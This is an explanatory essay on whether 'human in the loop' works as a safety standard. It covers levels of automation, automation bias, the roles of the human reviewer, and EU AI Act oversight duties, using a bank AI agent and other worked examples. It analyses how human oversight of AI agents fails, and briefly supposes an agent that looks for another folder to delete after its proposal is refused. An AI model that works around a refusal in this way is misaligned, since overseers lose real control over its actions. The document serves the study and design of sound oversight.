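# "Human in the loop" as a safety standard for AI-assisted design and operations

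## What "human in the loop" means and where the phrase comes from

"Human in the loop" means that an automated system's decision or action does not take effect until a person has contributed to it or approved it. People use the phrase about hospital software, weapons, office tools and AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps by themselves, such as editing files or running commands. They usually use it to reassure others that someone is there to catch the system's mistakes. Having a human in the loop is one form of human oversight, the wider activity of monitoring, questioning, correcting or stopping an AI system.

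It can be hard to identify that somebody. In AI-assisted design, AI produces specifications, drawings, interfaces or code that people will rely on. A maker of infusion pumps, for example, might have an AI system write the screen on which nurses enter a dose. A product manager types the request. A developer reads the code and accepts it. A nurse who works as a tester tries the prototype and writes up its faults, and a quality manager signs the release form. If the screen later accepts ten times the safe dose, the company can truthfully say that a human was in the loop. That human could be any of the four, including the nurse, who never saw the code, or the quality manager, who may never have seen the screen.

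AI-assisted operations, the use of AI to run, change or repair a system already in use, have the same problem. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to keep its servers running overnight. At three in the morning a disk is nearly full, and the agent proposes deleting a folder of old backups. This triggers a permission prompt, a request that a person approve one action before the agent carries it out. The engineer on call, half asleep, reads it on a phone's small screen and taps "approve". A platform team had decided months earlier which commands need a prompt, contractors had labelled some of the examples from which the model learned, and a shift supervisor was watching a dashboard the whole time. All of these people were in a loop of some sort, but only the engineer saw the proposed deletion before it happened.

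### Three lineages

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, distinguish three older uses of "human in the loop" that have been conflated in discussions of AI agents. They call these the aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning lineages.

In the aviation lineage, the person is there to prevent harm. Machinery does most of the work, and a pilot or operator watches it and steps in when it fails. The label "aviation" is slightly narrow, because this lineage includes control rooms as much as cockpits. Mitchell and colleagues cite two works for it, and one of them, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is mainly about process plants and takes only some of its examples from the flight deck.

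In the usage that comes from weapons, the person's job is instead to authorise force. A drone may find and follow a target, but a human decides whether to fire. Many people would want a human to make that decision even if the machine never made a mistake, because they object to a machine deciding to kill at all. In a chemical plant, the operator's consent would not matter if the automatic controls were perfect.

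In machine learning, the human in the loop supplies information. *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?* (Saxton, 2026), a note by a practitioner with a background in defence and operational technology, lists the tasks: labelling the training data, reviewing the odd cases that the model gets wrong, and signing off or correcting outputs. Mitchell and colleagues emphasise that developers can later use people's interactions with a system to train it further. Much of this work happens before the system is in use or between versions, so the person may have no power over any particular action.

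Saxton thinks the phrase is precise in machine learning, its proper home, and lost its precision when people applied it to weapons and autonomous systems. But even in machine learning, it seems to have covered both a worker with a defined task and a bystander. Stanford HAI's *AI in the Loop* (2022), an announcement for a conference at the university's institute for human-centred AI, complained that AI practitioners' use of the phrase already suggested a model that runs with minimal human influence and occasionally consults a person. The institute's faculty wanted to say "AI in the loop" instead, with people in charge and the AI assisting them.

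The bank's engineer does all three jobs with one tap. The engineer is supposed to catch any mistake before tapping, the tap authorises the deletion, and the agent's developer may later treat it as evidence that the proposal was a good one. An engineer who approves without reading still authorises the deletion, but hasn't checked it for mistakes and gives the developer a false signal.

### In, on and out of the loop

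The best-known classification of these arrangements comes from *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report on robotic weapons by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. It classifies the weapons by their level of human involvement. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop acts by itself, but an operator oversees it and can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop selects targets and delivers force without any human input.

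The same division works well enough outside warfare. A human is in the loop if the bank's agent waits for approval before deleting the folder, on the loop if a supervisor watches the deletion and can interrupt it, and out of the loop if the supervisor learns of it only afterward.

The boundaries are less clear than they look, though, mainly because an operator may have very little time to act. C-RAM is an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. According to a US Army publication cited by Human Rights Watch, a human operator certifies the target, which sounds like a person in the loop. But Peter W. Singer, an expert on robotic warfare quoted in the same report, says the operator has only a veto and half a second to use it. Human Rights Watch sensibly counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a human is nominally on the loop but the supervision is too limited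 to matter.

Well-informed writers can disagree about the person's role in a given system. Human Rights Watch described Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, as sending a recommendation to an operator who must decide almost at once whether to fire. Saxton lists Iron Dome among the systems that fire without a person approving each shot. The two accounts may describe different modes or years, but a reader who knew only that Iron Dome had "a human in the loop" could not tell which was right.

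Some arrangements don't fit neatly into any of the three categories. Saxton discusses drones that wait inside an area people have marked out in advance and strike whatever enters it. Their maker says the human role is "front-loaded", meaning that a person sets how the system should behave and then lets it run. The platform team at the bank did something similar when it decided which commands need a prompt. Those people exercised real control, possibly more than the engineer did, but they were not present when the action happened.

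Some later definitions avoid the loop metaphor. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) focuses on what triggers the attack, describing autonomous weapons as selecting and engaging targets on the basis of "sensor processing rather than human inputs". Saxton reports that the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, updated in January 2023, also avoids the metaphor and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though someone must still decide what is appropriate. Saxton suggests asking who has the authority to decide, whether there is time to intervene, whether an override exists and how tightly the system's operating limits confine it. Another proposal is to name the person's tasks: setting intent, protecting users, choosing models, verifying plans and deciding readiness to ship.

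### Levels of automation

Engineers had tried to be more exact much earlier. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) studied the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. A person on the surface can steer such an arm directly, or hand parts of the job to a computer and watch. The report set out a scale of ten levels to describe the possible divisions of labour, which later researchers reworded and applied to automation in general.

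In the best-known wording of the scale, the computer offers no help at level 1. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single recommendation at level 4, but the person still takes the action. At level 5 the computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only on request, at level 9 only if its program selects the event for reporting, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

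These levels are more precise than the loop terms. "In the loop" covers levels 2 to 5, so it describes both an engineer who chooses freely among all the ways to clear a disk and one who can only approve or reject the agent's single idea. That difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what a reviewer actually did. Level 6 is roughly a human on the loop, and from level 7 upwards the person learns of the action too late to prevent it.

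A single number for a whole system leaves out differences between its functions. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, revised the scheme to give each of four functions its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. The bank's agent may be at level 5 for carrying out actions, since it waits for approval, but near the top of the scale for gathering information, since nobody else reads the server logs. The engineer then approves a deletion based on facts that the agent selected. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A person who moves from doing a job to approving it may need different skills.

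### Responsibility, authority, accountability and liability

The levels describe how a person and a computer divide an action between them, but not what the person owes to anyone. Describing those obligations requires distinguishing four terms. Responsibility is the duty to carry out a stated task. Authority is the power to change, refuse or stop the work. Accountability is the duty to explain the outcome and bear its consequences within an organisation or profession. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm or be punished for it.

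In the infusion pump example, the nurse has the responsibility to test the screen and report its faults. She finds that it accepts ten times the safe dose and writes this on page nine of her report. Only the quality manager has the authority to delay the launch, and the quality manager signs without reading that page. After a patient is harmed, the head of engineering is accountable, and so has to explain the failure to the board and may lose the job over it. The company is liable and pays the patient's family. A human was in the loop throughout, but responsibility, authority, accountability and liability were each held by a different party.

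Many organisations separate the person who checks from the person who decides, often for good reasons. This becomes a problem when someone has a duty but lacks the power or the means to carry it out. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described an early form of this problem in automated workplaces, where more and more operators had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

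There may also be no one who can readily be held liable. Human Rights Watch considered who could be held liable for an unlawful attack by a fully autonomous weapon. It found that holding the commander who deployed the weapon, the programmer or the manufacturer liable would be difficult and arguably unfair, and a court cannot punish a robot. This argument concerns weapons that nobody meaningfully controls, and it does not apply directly to a pump or a bank, where the company is usually easy to find. But it does suggest that putting a person near the machine is a poor substitute for deciding in advance what that person is responsible for.

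### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

Even if an organisation assigns the right task to the right person and gives them the power to say no, research on automation offers at least two reasons to doubt that they will notice when the machine is wrong.

One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. An engineer shows this bias if a warning on the screen says that the folder holds the only copy, and they approve the deletion anyway because the agent is usually right. If nothing on the screen hints at a problem, the engineer who approves has been unlucky or badly informed. Singer saw automation bias among the operators of C-RAM, few of whom were willing to challenge what they took to be the machine's better judgement. Mitchell and colleagues list a related effect, anchoring: people agree with a system more often if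 they see its answer before they have formed their own, and a permission prompt is designed to show the answer first.

Bainbridge gave the other reason in a five-page paper. Designers who consider human operators unreliable automate everything they can, which leaves the operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. In practice, operators must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

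Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Bainbridge pointed out that an experienced operator who has spent a long time only monitoring may have become a novice. Yet people take over when something has already gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people retrieve what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

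The operator also needs to understand what the process is doing at that moment. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop this understanding, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

Watching may be the more hopeless of the two tasks, although it sounds easier. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task" when managers have installed the computer because it decides better and faster than a person. The operator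 cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can at most judge whether they look acceptable.

The irony in the title is that better automation gives operators less practice and leaves them with harder cases. The most successful systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge suggested a period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that isn't feasible. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, the system needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

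Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies of process control, flight and attention, and reports no experiment of its own. Mitchell and colleagues apply its argument to AI agents and further claim that overseeing such systems erodes the abilities that oversight requires. Some parts of Bainbridge's argument apply to agents better than others. An agent that halts at a permission prompt resembles Bainbridge's plant that can safely shut down, because the engineer has no unstable process to control and could, in principle, take an hour to decide. The points about knowledge and checking apply much better. An engineer who has not managed backups by hand for two years may not know what to look for, even given an hour.

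## Is the phrase too vague to be a safety standard?

An outsider should be able to check whether somebody has met a safety standard, so the standard has to state whom it binds, what they must do and when, what information and power they must have, and what counts as failure. "Buses must have safe brakes" states almost none of this. A standard that covers most of it would be "The depot mechanic must measure the brake pads every Monday and withdraw any bus whose pads are under three millimetres." An inspector could find violations of that standard by measuring the pads.

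Suppose an infusion pump maker promises a hospital that it designs its screens with a human in the loop. The hospital can't tell which of the company's staff must take part. That person must contribute or approve, which could mean redesigning the screen or pressing a button. The timing is a little clearer, because the person must act before the screen goes into use, but a half-second glance would be enough. The company doesn't promise to give the person any information, or any power except perhaps to withhold approval. It would clearly break its promise only if nobody took part, so it could keep the promise and still supply a screen that accepts ten times the safe dose.

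A usable standard can still include the phrase if it also states specific requirements. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes American railway rules that bind the designers of systems that automatically stop a train to prevent an accident. The designers must keep the operator "in the loop" for at least thirty minutes at a time and allow for limits on how much information an operator can process or remember. An inspector could check a design against much of this.

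### Vague, ambiguous and underspecified

*Human-in-the-Loop is too Vague*, a blog post by the software vendor Budibase, makes the usual complaint about the phrase. But people use "vague" to describe several problems that need different fixes.

A vague term, such as "tall", has no clear boundary. "Approved" is also vague, because it is unclear whether the operator of a gun system has approved a shot if they had half a second to object. A threshold, such as a minimum decision time, can fix this.

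The phrase is ambiguous because "loop" has at least two meanings, as Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing*. People who keep a colleague in the loop send her information and don't normally expect her to do anything. In a robot's control loop, information flows from the sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to the motors, so a person in that loop controls what the robot does. A lender could say that its compliance officer is in the loop because she gets a weekly email, while its customers imagine that she decides on each loan. Stating which meaning is intended would remove the ambiguity.

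An underspecified instruction may be clear but leave out details that someone needs to follow it. "Collect my mother from the airport" is underspecified if the city has two airports. Budibase suggests asking "which humans, when, and why", which are the details missing from "human in the loop".

"Human in the loop" has all of these faults, though underspecification seems to be the most harmful. The strict definition, which requires the action to wait for a person, removes much of the ambiguity, but the hospital still wouldn't know who checked the dose.

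### Nine reasons to add a person

Crootof and colleagues, who are American law professors, think that lawmakers often leave out something more basic: what they want the person for. They give nine possible roles, and say that the list is illustrative:

- corrective: fixing the system's errors, adapting its output to an unusual case or countering its bias
- resilience: taking over, or shutting the system down, when it breaks
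- justificatory: giving reasons for the decision
- dignitary: showing respect for the people whom the decision affects
- accountability: being someone whom others can hold liable or blame
- stand-in: serving as proof that somebody has done something about the risks of automation
- friction: slowing the system down
- warm body: keeping a job
- interface: helping users to deal with the system

One person often has several of these roles at once. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many of today's humans in the loop are stand-ins.

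What a human in the loop needs depends on their role. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains a decision needs to understand how the system reached it, but doesn't need to be able to change it. Someone who is there to take the blame needs neither. So an employer told only to put "a human in the loop" can't work out what authority or information that person needs.

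Some roles also conflict. Suppose that an algorithm predicted reoffending more accurately than judges do, which Crootof and colleagues regard as an immense "if". If the judge is there to improve accuracy, the court should restrict her power to depart from the algorithm, since most of her departures would make the predictions worse. But she may instead be there because a person facing prison deserves the judgement of another person, in which case she needs the freedom to depart from it, even at some loss of accuracy. A law that only requires a judge in the loop would allow either approach.

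People may also disguise one role as another. A trucking union might say that automated lorries need drivers to correct errors, when it mainly wants to protect jobs. Protecting jobs may be a good aim, but Crootof and colleagues argue that if nobody admits to it, lawmakers will overlook other ways to reduce errors, such as requiring better software.

### Whether people can do what the policy asks

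Even a clearly defined role may be impossible for anyone to perform. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 policy documents about how people should supervise algorithms in the public sector. He found them through searches for recent legislation, academic and news coverage, and the documentation of risk-assessment tools. They include 23 proposed or passed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two controversial kinds of tool, one used in criminal justice and the other in child welfare. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, which is close to a human in the loop.

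Green identified each document's central principle and found three approaches, each built around a characteristic word or phrase. Some documents restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a wording familiar from privacy law. Others use the word "meaningful", as in "meaningful human review". He then compared the tasks the documents assign to people with research on how people use algorithms.

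He concluded that the policies have two flaws. First, the great majority of the research suggests that people can't reliably perform the oversight the policies require. Second, as a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let vendors and agencies shift the blame to junior staff.

Green collected the documents he could find, so his sample can't show what share of the world's policies have these flaws. Crootof and colleagues overstate the sample when they cite it for the claim that over forty government policies in the United States require human oversight or involvement. The documents come from several parts of the world and include bills and guidance.

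Green's main objection would apply even to a precise policy. A policy could name the caseworker, the deadline, the evidence and the penalty, and still fail because caseworkers can't spot the errors in question. Green would make agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it. This suggests that the test of a standard should also include some evidence that people can do what it requires.

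### Claims that nobody can check

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, think that regulators confuse oversight with control. In their usage, control takes place before or during a system's operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight takes place afterwards or is part of management and policy, and it aims to detect failures, correct them or discourage future ones. Oversight can prevent a failure only if it leads to some form of control.

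An infusion pump can have both control and oversight. Software that refuses any dose above a fixed limit provides control even with nobody present. A nurse who must confirm each dose also provides control, if she has the time and knowledge to notice a wrong one. A committee that reviews last month's dosing errors provides oversight. "Human oversight" usually has a broader meaning than this, so a company that promised it could offer the committee when the hospital expected the nurse.

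Even a careful description depends on where someone draws the system's boundaries. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line whose products go to a human inspector. Managers can treat the line and the inspector as a single system with a human in the loop, or as an automated system with a separate check, even though the inspector does the same work in both cases.

They conclude that a developer who only states that there is a human in the loop hasn't shown that anyone meaningfully supervises the system. The developer has to argue that the method is good enough for the particular risk. Their template for documenting it has entries for the method, its timing, the risks it addresses, how humans are involved, the conditions under which it works, how it can fail and how it will be reviewed. The template would meet most of the test of a standard, but it doesn't explicitly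 require a named person or a statement of what that person may refuse.

Wilson and colleagues call the loose use of the phrase "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how green they are. They also see a legal incentive for it, because some European data protection rights apply only to decisions made solely by automated means. A company may therefore gain by pointing to a person somewhere in the process. The company also can't assume that the person improves the decisions. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combinations did worse on tasks that involved making decisions, but better on tasks that involved creating something.

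They recommend asking whether the person took part in training the system or in its decisions, how the person affects those decisions, and what evidence there is for that effect. These are good questions, but the paper doesn't measure how common humanwashing is. Its authors plan to survey and observe people at work to learn what humans "in the loop" do. Their claim that decision systems contain no real loop also fits credit scoring better than it fits an AI agent. The bank's agent deletes a folder, checks how much disk space that freed and then chooses its next step, so the results of its actions feed back into its decisions.

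### A formal treatment

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) try to define the phrase mathematically in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*. They use a concept from computability theory called an oracle machine, which is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. In their version, the outside source is a person.

A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs. The person may also press an emergency stop, but that power alone doesn't make a query real. This gives three set-ups.

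In trivial monitoring, the machine makes no real queries. For an input x, the result is g(x), where g is the function the machine computes, or nothing if the person stops the machine. In endpoint action, the machine makes one real query and outputs the person's answer. The output is f(h(x)), where h(x) is what the machine computes and shows the person, and f is the person's judgement. In involved interaction, the machine makes more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, and can base each query on earlier answers.

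Chiodo and colleagues illustrate this with a route planner. A driver who can only accept or reject one route is a trivial monitor. A driver who picks from several routes performs an endpoint action. A driver who discusses destinations, departure times and stops with the planner while it plans the route has an involved interaction.

Counting the questions a planner asks can be misleading. A planner that asks a fixed series of twenty yes-or-no questions could in theory replace them with a single choice at the end, from a list of every combination of answers. That list would have 2^20, or 1,048,576, entries. A person can answer twenty questions but can't compare a million options, so the two methods aren't equivalent in practice.

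The scheme is useful for examining permission prompts. Suppose the bank's engineer refuses to let the agent delete the old backups. If the agent then stops, the engineer was a trivial monitor. If it looks for another folder to delete, the engineer's answer has changed what happens next, and the same prompt was a real query. Two products with identical screens can therefore belong to different categories, so a buyer has to ask what the agent does after a "no". The categories also don't fully match the older terms. Chiodo and colleagues equate trivial monitoring with a human on the loop, but an engineer whose approval the agent must wait for is normally in the loop.

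They also claim there is an "unavoidable" trade-off between explaining a decision and attributing responsibility for it. The person learns something about what the machine is doing from each real query, so more queries break one black box into several smaller ones. But a long exchange also makes it harder to identify which human or machine decision caused a bad result. With only one approval at the end, the human's part is easy to identify, but the machine's reasoning stays hidden.

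To test the claim, suppose the bank's agent asks five questions before it clears the disk, then deletes the only copy of some customer records. The log shows that the engineer, answering from memory, said a second copy existed. The machine in the formal model is deterministic, so the same input and answers always give the same output. If the bank's agent were also deterministic, the bank could rerun the exchange with only that answer changed and see whether the records survived. The extra questions would then make the cause easier to find. The claim is more convincing if two answers together caused the deletion, if the agent behaves differently on each run, or if nobody kept the log.

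So the trade-off is a reasonable warning about some systems, but Chiodo and colleagues don't prove that it holds for all of them. They argue for it informally, and their definitions contain no measure of explainability or responsibility. When a system follows ten published rules and needs one signature, it can be easy both to explain the system and to assign responsibility for its results. Chiodo and colleagues also conflate causing a result with having a duty. The bank could decide beforehand that the engineer is responsible for facts about backups and the platform team for the deletion rules. Their responsibilities would then be clear, even if nobody could calculate how much each answer contributed to the loss.

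### The case for open wording

Lawyers use "standard" in a special sense, as distinct from a rule. "Do not exceed 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule, while "drive with reasonable care" is a standard, because the driver and the court must decide what care requires in fog or near a school. Green uses this distinction to describe the work of judges and welfare officials. Rules make their decisions more consistent, standards let them consider individual circumstances, and nobody has an objective answer to how much of each is right.

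Rules also become outdated when technology changes quickly. A rule that a developer must inspect every line of AI-written code may have been tolerable when AI only completed the lines a developer was typing. Agents can now write code faster than people can inspect it, and *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, an article on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, warns that people who insist on inspecting every line become a bottleneck. A duty of reasonable care would remain workable as the tools change.

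The example of "reasonable care" is a good defence of open wording, but a weaker defence of "human in the loop". "Reasonable care" describes how well someone must behave, so a court can compare a driver with careful drivers. On its own, "human in the loop" requires only that someone take part, so a clerk who approves everything would meet the standard.

The US Defense Department's call for "appropriate levels" of human judgement over autonomous weapons is deliberately flexible, and it works better as a standard than "human in the loop". The operator of a missile defence system may have seconds to act, while a commander planning a strike may have days, so it would be odd to give both the same rule. The word "appropriate" also gives critics grounds to argue that a weapon was used with too little human judgement for what it does, even if somebody pressed the button.

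Another defence is that the phrase at least rules out full automation. Crootof and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to find fraud. Without human involvement, the system flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check, charged those who didn't reply, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% when a person reviewed the case. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

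A minimal requirement might have spared many of these people. But the figures don't come from an experiment, and the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the rest. A person in the loop may also be much better than nobody, but an error rate of 44% is still far too high to call safe.

The last defence, which doesn't depend on accuracy, comes from people who hold that letting a machine decide something important about a person treats that person as an object. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak form of this view. In the strong form, a decision is more humane simply because a human made it. In the weak form, which they find more palatable, the human matters because she can listen, consider individual circumstances or let the affected person object. A powerless official might satisfy the strong form but would do little to satisfy the weak one.

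There is some evidence that people care about this. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Martin and Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But it mattered much more whether someone had gathered the data for that decision or a third party had compiled it. Many decisions also raise no concern about dignity, such as those about old backups or, as Crootof and colleagues observe, incoming missiles. The concern is much stronger when a bank refuses someone a loan.

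Open-ended wording seems defensible in a law or a statement of principle, as long as someone is responsible for specifying what it requires in practice. In most companies that person is a manager, who has to tell particular people what to do.

### Naming the person's tasks

One way to make the phrase more specific is to replace "a human is in the loop" with five tasks for the human: setting intent, protecting users, choosing models, verifying plans and deciding whether the work is ready to ship. Practitioners have proposed several versions of this, which overlap but differ.

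Osmani (2026) argues in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* that when AI agents build software in a repeatable process, human judgement moves to the start of the work, where people settle the intent and the shape of the system, and to the end, where they weigh the evidence and the risk and take ownership of what ships. An opinion piece in the software trade publication SD Times, written by an employee of the software vendor Quickbase, says people should set direction and constraints and decide where judgement is needed. It objects to having people approve outcomes they didn't design and take the blame if things go wrong. The chiefmartec newsletter article *not all humans in the loop are equal* suggests deciding how much human responsibility to add based on how uncertain, consequential and reversible a decision is. All three argue from experience, and none tests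 one division of labour against another.

For the maker of infusion pumps, the five tasks might look like this:

| Task | A question someone must answer | A failure that others could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Setting intent | Which doses should the screen accept, and for which patients? | Nobody wrote down a maximum dose. |
| Protecting users | How could a tired nurse enter the wrong dose? | The tester reported a tenfold dose and nobody acted on it. |
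| Choosing models | Which AI model may write dosing code? | The developer used a model that nobody had tried on such code. |
| Verifying plans | Will the proposed change keep the alarms and limits working? | The reviewer approved a plan that removed the limit. |
| Deciding readiness to ship | Is the evidence good enough to release the screen? | The quality manager signed while the dose fault was still open. |

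This is a big improvement on the phrase alone, because the company can put a name beside each question and an auditor can look for the answer. But a task is only part of a standard, and "verifying plans" doesn't specify who verifies the plans, how much time they have, what information they see or whether they can reject a plan. Unless the company adds these details, all five phrases will still be underspecified.

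The list also fits design better than operations. "Ship" is the wrong word for an action such as deleting a backup folder. A plan that looked sensible may go wrong once it is running, so people who run systems also have to watch them, interrupt them and repair the damage. The list has no obvious place for those jobs. "Protecting users" is more of a goal than a task, and read literally it leaves out the patient attached to the pump, who never uses the screen. A company could deal with these problems by interpreting the tasks broadly, but it would need to write the interpretation down.

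### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose a different set of five levels. They define an agent's autonomy as how far its designers intend it to operate without the user's involvement, and they treat this as a choice separate from the agent's capability. Each level is named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

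They imagine a user asking the same agent, at every level, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI. An operator plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked. A collaborator divides the work with the agent, and can edit its plan or take over its part. When the user is a consultant, the agent leads and asks for the user's preferences and expert knowledge. A consultant can pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to take control directly. An approver hears from the agent only in certain situations, and an observer watches it work.

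These roles describe how one user relates to one agent during a piece of work, while the five tasks are decisions over the life of a product that five different people may make. The two lists can be used together. For example, the pump's developer might be a collaborator when planning code and an approver when the agent runs tests. Feng's roles describe the interaction itself better. They are less useful for the bank's platform team, which wrote the rules for the prompts but wasn't using the agent that night.

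A bigger problem with using the roles as a standard for human involvement is that Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI system. An agent could therefore have a "user as an approver" with no human involved.

The names of the levels can also be confusing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes both Feng's levels and an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues. In Morris's "AI as a consultant", the AI takes on substantial work only when a person calls on it, while in Feng's "user as a consultant", the agent takes the initiative and asks the person for advice. An engineer told only that an agent works at "consultant level" could be wrong about whether the AI or the person is the consultant.

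Summaries also differ on what an approver does. In *Defining AI Agents*, the approver has to step in only when the agent meets an obstacle it can't resolve. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' own agents by risk, the approver gives the agent permission to proceed in specified risky situations. The bank's agent knew how to delete the folder, so it met no obstacle. It would have gone ahead under the first description but might have had to ask under the second.

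In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) report a related difficulty with a draft survey of developers who use coding agents. The draft asked about autonomy in terms of Feng's five roles. People who tried it found the options difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers switched to a five-point scale running from close human supervision to independent work by the agent. The think-aloud sessions had only three participants, and a survey gives people less explanation than an employer could. But the participants had trouble with the roles even when describing their own work, so a manager who tells an engineer to be "the approver" should probably explain what to approve and when.

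## What laws and official standards require of the human

Several laws now describe the human's role in more detail than the phrase "human in the loop" does, but they cover different things. Applying each law to the same arrangement makes the differences easier to see.

Suppose a supermarket chain hires staff in Germany, Britain and California. An AI system reads each application and recommends rejecting or interviewing the applicant. A recruiter must approve each recommendation before a letter goes out. She approves 200 a day and spends 20 seconds on each, reading the system's score and its three-line summary. She can open the full application or change the recommendation. The chain has given her a morning's training.

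The approvals take her about 67 minutes a day. If she spent a full eight hours on them, she would have nearly two and a half minutes per applicant, so the number of applications alone doesn't force this pace. By the strict definition, she is a human in the loop because nothing takes effect until she clicks.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight, but they apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring and the safety components of transport systems among the high-risk uses. The chain can't avoid the rules by arguing that its recruiter is involved. According to Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, the Commission's draft guidelines say that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose.

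These rules don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Lawmakers delayed the rules partly because technical standards were late, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready. A system already on the market before its date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the chain buys its software in early 2027, it might stay outside the rules for years.

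The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. Here the software vendor is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

Article 14 is mainly about the provider. Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 14*, which includes the 2026 amendments, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

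- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The deployer must stop using the system if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk, as the Act defines one, even when used as instructed.

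The Act is a big improvement on the bare phrase "human in the loop" because it identifies which organisation owes which duty and requires the overseer to have both information and power. An inspector could ask to see the override button and the training records.

The vendor could plausibly meet Article 14 even with this recruiter, because the article governs what the system enables her to do. It is unclear whether the chain meets Article 26. She has some training and the authority to overrule the system, but "necessary support" may or may not include enough time, and the Act sets no minimum. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. If the vendor's instructions required reviewers to read the whole application before rejecting anyone, approving rejections in 20 seconds would breach the chain's duty to follow those instructions, and the logs might well be enough to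 prove it.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd from camera footage. Under Article 14(5), the deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule doesn't set a minimum review time either, so two reviewers taking 20 seconds each might pass. EU or national law can also waive the second check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can do great harm.

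The duty concerning automation bias may be the hardest to enforce. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act puts too much of the burden on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the recruiter could explain automation bias correctly in a quiz and then go back to approving a recommendation every 20 seconds because her employer accepts that pace.

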